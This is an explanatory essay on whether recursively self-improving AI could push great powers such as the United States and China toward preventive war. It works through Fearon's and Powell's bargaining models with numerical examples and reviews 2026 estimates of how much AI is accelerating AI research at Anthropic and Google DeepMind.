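# Recursively self-improving AI and the incentive for great powers to strike first

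## Self-improving AI, preventive war and why states usually bargain

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, so that progress in AI can speed itself up. If this happened inside one country, that country might gain power faster than its rivals could respond. Scholars of war and of AI policy differ on whether a state that expects a rival to make such a gain could reasonably decide that war now is its least bad option. They have mostly considered the United States and China, which lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence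 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see reasons for doubt, but they think either power might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before it would accept a rival's lasting superiority.

### AGI, superintelligence and the feedback loop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. The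 argument about war does not need a settled definition, because the growth in power would alarm a rival whatever the AI is called.

In this feedback loop, AI systems write code, propose experiments and run them. Engineers, or other AI systems, use the results to build a better system, which then does the same work faster or finds improvements that its predecessor missed. Rendall and colleagues describe the same loop in hardware, where AI could improve the design of AI chips and the capacity to make them in quantity. They see its early stages in the work that AI coding agents already do for AI developers. A developer can also copy a finished system as many times as its computers allow, so one better system can quickly become many. Progress may still not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Even a very good design has to pass through procurement, factories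 and military training before it changes what a state can do.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack when it expects that fighting later, against a stronger rival, would be worse. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) recounts that German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared how strong Russia's military would become. A state launches a pre-emptive attack when the enemy seems about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in the Sinai, although *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) disputes that description. "First strike" covers both kinds of attack.

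A war can involve both motives. Dan Reiter, a political scientist cited in an article from the Carnegie Council, found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the war of 1967. By contrast, states that start wars commonly have preventive motives.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) similarly holds that a state may be justified in striking first if a rival is actually preparing for war, but not just because the rival is growing more powerful. By that standard, an attack on a country's AI laboratories would ordinarily be preventive, since the attacker fears a capability that does not yet exist. Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as attacks, along with missile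 strikes, so a preventive attack on an AI project need not look like the start of a war, though it could lead to one.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. Fearon argued that an explanation of war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred, as well as what a state had to gain by fighting. He thought that several standard explanations failed this test. The absence of a world government explains why nothing prevents war, but not why a state would choose something so destructive. A shift in power between two states is also an incomplete explanation, because the rising state could in principle offer the declining one enough concessions to avoid war.

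A small example shows why a settlement should exist. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that they can divide and that is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A will accept any share above 0.5. War is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B will concede up to 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. At a 60–40 split, for instance, each state gets the share it could expect to win in a war and avoids the 0.1 loss.

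This set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war is called the bargaining range. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the costs. If A grew stronger and its chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would shift in A's favour, running from 0.7 to 0.9, but it would not close. A weak state therefore expects a worse bargain than a strong one, but weakness alone gives neither state a reason to fight.

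Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling, so they would not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. The prize must also be divisible. He considers none of these assumptions especially strong, though he names Hitler as a possible exception to the second.

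### Three ways bargaining can fail

The first is private information combined with a motive to bluff. States know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they can gain by misrepresenting them. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B, based on its own secrets, puts A's chance at only 0.3. A wants more than 0.5 and B will now concede no more than 0.4, so no split satisfies both. If they shared their secrets, their estimates would converge. But a weak state would also claim to be strong, so a claim of strength proves little, and the evidence that would prove it may reveal the war plan.

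Fearon finds this pattern in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved, but they could hardly tell the Russians how they planned to win.

AI seems likely to produce such disagreements. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can count planes and missiles, but their measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the same difficulty as a reason why bargaining might break down, though he is writing about war between AI systems and humanity. When two governments have the same facts and still disagree because the matter is too complex, Fearon does not count this as a fully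 rational cause of war. He allows, however, that it may explain more disagreements about relative power than secrets do. Honest error about AI seems at least as likely as successful concealment, because no state has ever used the technology in a major war.

Bargaining can also fail when both sides have full information, if one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break the deal. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather they both lived than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should trust.

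The same thing can happen between states when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, with costs still at 0.1 each. A can expect 0.65 from a surprise attack and will not settle for less. B can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from its own surprise attack, so it will leave A no more than 0.55. Any division of the prize therefore gives at least one of them a reason to attack. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars by itself, because European governments in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons they then used. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

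Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be moderate later, but its rival knows that the state will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that a government that fears for its country's survival under a rival's AI-enabled dominance might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

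Indivisible stakes are the remaining possibility. If the parties cannot divide the prize, there may be no settlement inside the bargaining range. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would sit on the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing of the three, because states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, or even draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, since a lottery would spare both sides the war if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. World dominance through AI might, like a throne, have room for only one holder, but the winner could still share the wealth, the medicines and access to the systems themselves. The difficulty is that the other states have no way to make the winner keep sharing them.

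Fearon's account covers only states that act as single, rational decision-makers. He sets aside wars that leaders start irrationally or because other people will suffer the consequences, though he doesn't deny that these wars matter. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient. States often keep secrets from one another and distrust one another's promises for decades without fighting. A sound argument that AI creates a commitment problem would therefore show that there is a danger of war, but not how large it is.

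### Nuclear weapons and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it expect too much harm in return. Between nuclear powers, this depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. States secure this ability by hiding and dispersing their weapons, for instance on submarines and mobile launchers, so that no attacker can be confident of destroying them all. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in return if it attacked. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this central to why the two never entered total war.

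The effect does not depend on the two sides being equal. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

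Nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war in the bargaining example. If it raises each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.8, war is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to A, which would do better to give up the entire prize. But costs in the model are relative to the value of what is at stake. A government that expects to lose its independence if it does nothing has far more at stake than one disputing a border province, so the same destruction is a smaller cost in the model. Much of the disagreement about a first strike over AI is about whether a frightened government would think the destruction or the loss of independence worse.

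Nuclear deterrence protects both the state that is ahead in AI (the leader) and the state that is behind (the laggard). An attack on the leader's data centres could bring nuclear retaliation, and the leader cannot safely conquer a laggard that can still destroy its cities. The laggard therefore has a reason to strike only if it expects AI to remove its own protection, and it would have to strike while the leader could still retaliate.

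### The premises of the case for striking first

The argument that a state could rationally strike first over AI needs all six premises below. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that decisions for war depend on what governments believe, so any of these premises can influence a government that accepts it, even if the premise is false.

1. The shift in power is large and fast. If AI raises national power slowly, or if rivals soon catch up, the laggard can adjust and has little to gain from a desperate act.

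2. It would let the leader dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. Writers on the subject speak of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's terms on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could provide one, and Fearon, in his 2025 chapter, thinks it unlikely.

3. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint. A state's conduct while rivals can still resist it may reveal little about its conduct once they cannot, and the officials who made the promise may by then have left office.

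4. Rivals can see the shift coming. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to do, will not go to war over it.

5. An attack would stop the shift at bearable cost. It has to do enough damage to the leader's AI programme to change the outcome, without bringing on retaliation worse than the future that the attacker fears.

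6. No alternative is better. China, for example, might let American companies reach AGI first, obtain their methods through espionage and try to put the technology to use more effectively, a "fast follower" strategy that Mueller considers possible. Negotiated limits on both sides, or a faster AI programme of its own, might also leave the laggard better off than a war.

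## Why a rapid shift in power can make war now look rational

A rising state stands to gain so much from a large, fast shift in power that it could make concessions to its rival in exchange for peace and still benefit. But it would have to make most of those concessions later, when it no longer needed to. Fearon formalized this argument in 1995, and Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. A small model can show how it works.

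### A prize divided over ten periods

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 in each of N periods, and one state is declining. If the declining state goes to war now, it wins with probability p. If it waits one period, its chance of winning falls to q and stays there. The winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on and the loser gets nothing, so war now is worth Np − c to the declining state, where c is its losses from fighting.

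After the shift, the rising state makes the offers, and it offers only just enough to prevent a war. War at that point would be worth (N − 1)q − c to the declining state, so it can expect that much over all the remaining periods. If the figure is negative, the declining state would not fight, and it gets nothing. The rising state may have promised more, but nobody can make it keep that promise, and both states know this in advance.

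The declining state can therefore count on a generous concession only if it receives it now. The rising state can hand over at most the whole of the current prize. The declining state's best peace is therefore worth 1 + max(0, (N − 1)q − c), where "max" means the larger of the two figures in the brackets. It fights if Np − c is greater. Four cases with ten periods show the range of results.

| Chance of winning now (p) | Chance after the shift (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Result |
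|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.05 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | War |

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45, it does slightly better by keeping the peace than by fighting now. It will still be strong enough next period to insist on 3.05 from the nine remaining prizes, and the 1 it receives now brings its total to 4.05.

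When the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1, it can't credibly threaten to fight later, because a later war would bring an expected 0.9 and cost 1. If it doesn't fight now, it would get one whole prize and then nothing, so it fights. Both sides would do better by splitting every prize evenly. If the rising state's cost is also 1, each side expects 4 from fighting and would get 5 from the split. The rising state would gladly promise that split now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it became stronger.

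Raising the cost of war to 5 restores peace, because war is then worth nothing to the declining state. That state accepts one payment and then submits, since fighting would be worse. The break-even cost is 4, or two-fifths of the total to be divided over the ten periods.

In the last case, the declining state attacks even though it expects only a one-in-four chance of winning. That chance of ten prizes is worth 2.5, or 1.5 after subtracting the losses from fighting, while peace is worth only 1. With q at zero, the state would fight at any chance of winning above 0.2. A government can therefore choose a war it knows it will probably lose, if the peace on offer is bad enough.

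### Why nobody has to be mistaken or malicious

Both states in the model know and agree on all the numbers. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects the other to attack it later. His example is Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over it because the United States relied on oil.

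Even a rising state that is not greedy may be unable to promise restraint credibly. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders in 1914 might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack by Germany and Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more assertive policy whatever its wider aims, because Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. He thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

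Better information does not solve this problem and can make war more likely. Powell criticises accounts in which states fight only because they are unsure of each other. Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in the late 1930s, and after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. A government with excellent intelligence about a rival's AI programme might similarly conclude that it had to act, or it might be reassured.

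Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to attack now. But a threat to start a hopeless war is hard to believe, though a secure second-strike capability may make it more credible.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

Suppose that the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but in nine equal steps, one per period. War now is worth 4, as before. War in the next period would be worth 9 × 0.456 − 1 = 3.1, so the rising state has to give up only 0.9 now to keep the peace, which it can take from this period's prize. It has to give up 0.81 in the following period and less in each one after that. By the end, the declining state has received 4, exactly what war now was worth, and is as weak as it would have been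 after a sudden shift.

When power shifts gradually, the rising state can keep the peace because each period brings a new prize, and it can give the declining state enough of that prize to make up for the power lost in that period. A sudden shift puts the whole loss into one period. A single prize can compensate the declining state for a fall in power from 0.5 to about 0.44, but not for a fall to 0.1.

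Whether a shift counts as gradual, however, depends on the length of the future. Krainin (2015) shows that a relatively slow shift can also cause preventive war if it persists, and that the war may come only after a delay. Something similar can happen in the simple model if there are a hundred periods instead of ten. A fall of one percentage point, from 0.5 to 0.49, then reduces the value of war by 100 × 0.5 − 99 × 0.49 = 1.49, which is more than the rising state can concede at once.

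### Powell's general condition

War breaks out easily in these examples partly because the rising state makes every offer and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell derives a stricter condition, under which bargaining fails no matter which side makes the offers.

He starts from what each state could secure by fighting, which he describes as the payoff it can "lock in". The rising state will never settle for less than it could lock in after the shift. The most it can credibly offer is therefore the current prize, plus whatever would be left of the later prizes once it had taken that amount. If the declining state can lock in more than this by fighting now, no believable offer is good enough. In Powell's notation, war follows when

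δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)].

M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> are the amounts the rising and the declining state can lock in, t is the current period, and B is the value of all present and future prizes. The factor δ, slightly below 1, is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the rising state's gain from the shift, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, the value that war would waste.

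Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, ignoring δ and giving both sides a cost of 1. Each state can lock in 4 by fighting now, which leaves a surplus of 10 − 8 = 2. After the shift, the rising state can lock in 9 × 0.9 − 1 = 7.1. Its gain of 3.1 exceeds the surplus, so war follows no matter which side makes the offers. If the chance fell only to 0.25, the rising state would gain 1.75, which is less than the surplus. A declining state with enough bargaining power could then get terms it preferred to war, but it would still fight if the rising state dictated the terms. For this reason, Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts.

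The same condition applies to pre-emptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The condition also applies to disputes over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, because a state that concedes them is weaker in the next round of bargaining. Powell finds the same mechanism within countries, in coups and long civil wars.

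Powell also describes a route to war that needs no sudden shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of an indefinite deterrent might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In Powell's model, war can start this way when it would destroy a smaller share of the two states' resources than they spend on deterring each other. An endless AI arms race could be very expensive, but it is hard to imagine it using up more resources than a nuclear war would destroy.

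### How closely behaviour follows the theory

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon doubts, however, that Germany's fear of Russia's growth alone caused the war of 1914, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary have its way. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

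Laboratory evidence suggests that the thresholds are less sharp in practice. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage game very like the model above. In each stage, a rising player offered a division of a prize, and a declining player accepted or fought. The declining player had good odds of winning a fight in the first stage and poor odds in the second. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, and when the rising player could commit in advance to its second offer. The theory predicts certain war under some of the rules and no war under others, but the differences in the experiment were much smaller. Letting players exchange messages and pairing the same two players repeatedly each reduced the number of wars. When fighting was very costly, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player made the largest possible first offer.

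These players risked experimental payoffs, not the survival of their countries, so the results cannot show how often governments would fight. But they suggest that the model is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the risk of war than for predicting whether a particular war will happen.

### What self-improving AI would change

In the case most writers consider, the United States is the rising state and China is the declining one, although China has been rising for decades by most other measures. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to affect three quantities in the model.

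The size of the shift matters. A decisive strategic advantage would push q close to zero, because the laggard could no longer resist successfully. The speed of the shift matters too. A period in the model is roughly the time the two sides need to agree on a concession and deliver it. If negotiations take a year and the balance of power changes within months, the whole shift falls inside one period, and the laggard cannot be compensated step by step.

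The third quantity is how long the result lasts. In the earlier example, the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the winner's position lasted three periods instead of ten, war would be worth only 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the laggard would take the peace worth 1. A longer-lasting result makes war more attractive. If it lasted a hundred periods, war had a cost of 10 and the laggard had no hope of winning later, the laggard would fight at any chance of success above 11 per cent.

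Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this reasoning to AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, including weapons research. Cotton-Barratt points out that states mostly keep their promises today because they will have to deal with one another again. A state that breaks its word can expect sanctions, and one that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. But a state that got far enough ahead might take control of the whole world and leave nobody able to punish it. Its rival, foreseeing this, might see no better option than to start a war while it still could. On this argument, the rival objects to having no guarantee that the leader would keep its promises, rather than to superintelligence itself.

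Cotton-Barratt distinguishes situations where no stable peace exists from those where one exists but leaders fail to find it. Rapid change makes the second kind more likely too, because governments may misread an unprecedented situation or hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. Cotton-Barratt is not confident about any estimate of the absolute risk, but considers it serious enough to rank alongside misaligned AI and permanent totalitarian rule.

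*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a post on an internet forum, reaches the opposite conclusion about a fast takeoff. It argues that if the dominant country is about to pull ahead, its challenger is too weak to attack. If the challenger is about to pull ahead, the dominant country will hold back for fear of nuclear retaliation, much as the United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets built their nuclear arsenal. But the challenger's weakness doesn't rule out an attack, because in the model a state can rationally attack when it expects to lose. The point about retaliation is stronger. If the odds are even now and poor later, any cost of war above 4 is enough to prevent an attack, and the cost of a nuclear war could easily exceed that.

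A real laggard would also be unsure whether the shift was coming. Patell and Guest think this makes reassurance easier, since a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. In the model, this holds only when the war cost is high. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will either fall from 0.5 to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. With a war cost of 1, the laggard attacks if it thinks the chance of the fall is above about 14 per cent, while with a cost of 3.5 it attacks only if it thinks that chance is above 50 per cent.

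### If war does not settle the matter

The model makes war look attractive partly because the winner takes everything from then on. In Powell's basic version, war eliminates one of the states. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how a war that both states survive could solve the commitment problem. The loser may recover, and if it does, the distrust that started the war will return.

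This objection matters a great deal for AI. Neither China nor the United States could hope to eliminate the other without suffering nuclear retaliation. A realistic attack would aim to destroy data centres or disrupt research, and the leader could rebuild. Suppose a successful strike preserves the old balance, and with it half of each prize, for only a limited number of periods before the shift happens. Even if the strike is certain to work and the attacker loses only 1 by launching it, the balance has to last more than four periods for the strike to be better than a peace worth 1. If the strike works half the time, the balance has to last more than eight. A strike that delayed the leader by one or two periods would make the attacker worse off, and the attacker might have to strike again each time the leader recovered.

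The attacker could still gain if it used the delay well, for example to catch up or to negotiate limits it could not get before. The value of a strike then depends on what the attacker can do with the extra time, which the simple model leaves out.

### If states are not single actors

A government may also gain from a war that harms its country. Powell works through a case in which the ruling faction fears losing office. Suppose a faction controls 80 per cent of its state's wealth while in power and 20 per cent when out of power. It has an even chance of keeping power if there is peace, but is sure to keep it after a victory. The state would win a war half the time, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. The faction therefore expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the prize from fighting. In peace it expects only half of whatever its state receives, so it will reject any settlement that gives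 the state less than 0.72. The rival state will concede no more than 0.55, so the two cannot reach a deal, although both countries as a whole would benefit from one and the balance of power between them has not changed.

Cotton-Barratt worries that AI could weaken the usual checks on such leaders. A dictator might hope to rule without other people's support, and even elected leaders might come to believe that elections would no longer decide their future. Divided government can also favour peace, since people who would suffer from a war may be able to block it.

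In the United States, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, so the government that might promise restraint is not the one building the systems. This makes the promise harder to give and to believe. A foreign government may also ignore the distinction between these companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

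### If the leader can pay in advance

The rising state in the model can give away only the current prize. If it could hand over something lasting before the shift, the laggard's reason to attack might disappear. In the case where the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, an irrevocable third of each of the nine later prizes would raise its value for peace from 1 to 4, the same as its value for war. The rising state would keep 6, compared with the 4 it could expect from fighting, so it could offer slightly more and leave both sides better off than they would be with war.

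States can also bargain over power itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this possibility to a two-period model with full information and finds that war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable. Chadefaux cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers negotiated the removal of Soviet missiles that would have greatly strengthened Moscow's bargaining position once operational. Fearon gives the older example of "compensation", in which a European power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains.

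This seriously challenges the claim that a fast AI takeoff must lead to war. Some of the shift depends on policy, and *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, reports work by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro on power shifts that states choose to bring about. But Chadefaux also identifies obstacles: third parties, domestic politics, and capabilities that states cannot easily convert or divide. If the American government gave China advanced chips, it would also strengthen China against Taiwan and Japan, and it would have to defend the decision to American voters.

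Some concessions would also survive the shift better than others. Shares in American AI companies would give Chinese holders a claim on future profits, but that claim would depend on American courts and law. Access to a model over the internet would be even less secure, because the provider could switch it off. Chips in China would be harder to take back, and they would add to both China's income and its capability. Cotton-Barratt similarly calls for agreements to share power as well as benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake.

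Patell and Guest consider an arrangement in which the United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. If the United States broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest see two problems arising from the size of the shift in power. Chips that are valuable today might be worth little to a country with far more powerful AI, and that country might be able to take them back by force. Whatever the leader gives up in advance is therefore most useful if it preserves the laggard's ability to resist and keeps its value as the leader's AI improves.

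## How large, fast and lasting an AI lead could be

The case for striking first depends on a shift in power that is large, fast and lasting. In AI, all three depend on how much faster research becomes as AI does more of it, and on how long a rival takes to follow. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. Recursive self-improvement could make each month of this seemingly small lead matter much more.

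### What a few months could be worth

Suppose the laggard follows the same path as the leader but L months later, and AI makes both sides' research m times faster. The leader is then ahead by L × m months of progress at the pace before AI sped up research. For example, if research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead equals 60 months, or five years, of progress at the old pace.

Most of this gap opens while only the leader has accelerated. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster in January and the laggard's in July. By July the leader has made 60 months of ordinary progress and the laggard six, so the gap has grown from six months of ordinary progress to 60. After that both move at the same speed and the gap stops growing. In calendar time the lead is six months throughout, because the laggard reaches each point six months after the leader.

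If the two sides' speeds differ, the gap keeps growing. Against a leader with a tenfold speed-up, a laggard with fewer chips might manage only a fivefold one and fall behind by five more months of ordinary progress every month. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. He adds that research does not have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. A constant tenfold speed-up would already bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

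### How much AI has sped up research so far

The most detailed public estimate of m is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

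METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR settled on about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

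If AI doubles the pace of progress (m = 2), a six-month lead is worth a year of ordinary progress. If m is 1.4, the same lead is worth about eight months. Neither seems enough to leave a great power helpless, so the argument for a decisive lead depends on m rising much further.

METR's estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the same acceleration may not apply to "messy" tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* gives a similar warning about an earlier speed-up, which came with the first reasoning models in 2024. Readers also can't check much of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

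METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of it to the computers on which researchers test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

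The pace of AI progress has risen much less than the pace of the researchers' own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast to double the overall pace, and Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Some of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further.

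Counts of code can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of research and concludes from several economic models that AI coding tools have more than doubled a researcher's output.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that the speed-up was not yet that large. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated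 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

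Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. Both companies' findings could be right, since they use different indexes and may use AI differently. But a doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence of a doubling everywhere.

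No company has removed people from the process of building AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

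### Whether the acceleration could feed on itself

Better AI speeds up research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and colleagues weigh these two effects in a model that Ord sets out. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research work. If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, the speed at which A improves is proportional to A<sup>r</sup>, where

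r = 1 + λ − β.

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.9, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the acceleration does not last.

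When each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, A reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The claim is that the model could describe progress well over a large range before it broke down. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, make a more definite prediction. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they say that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

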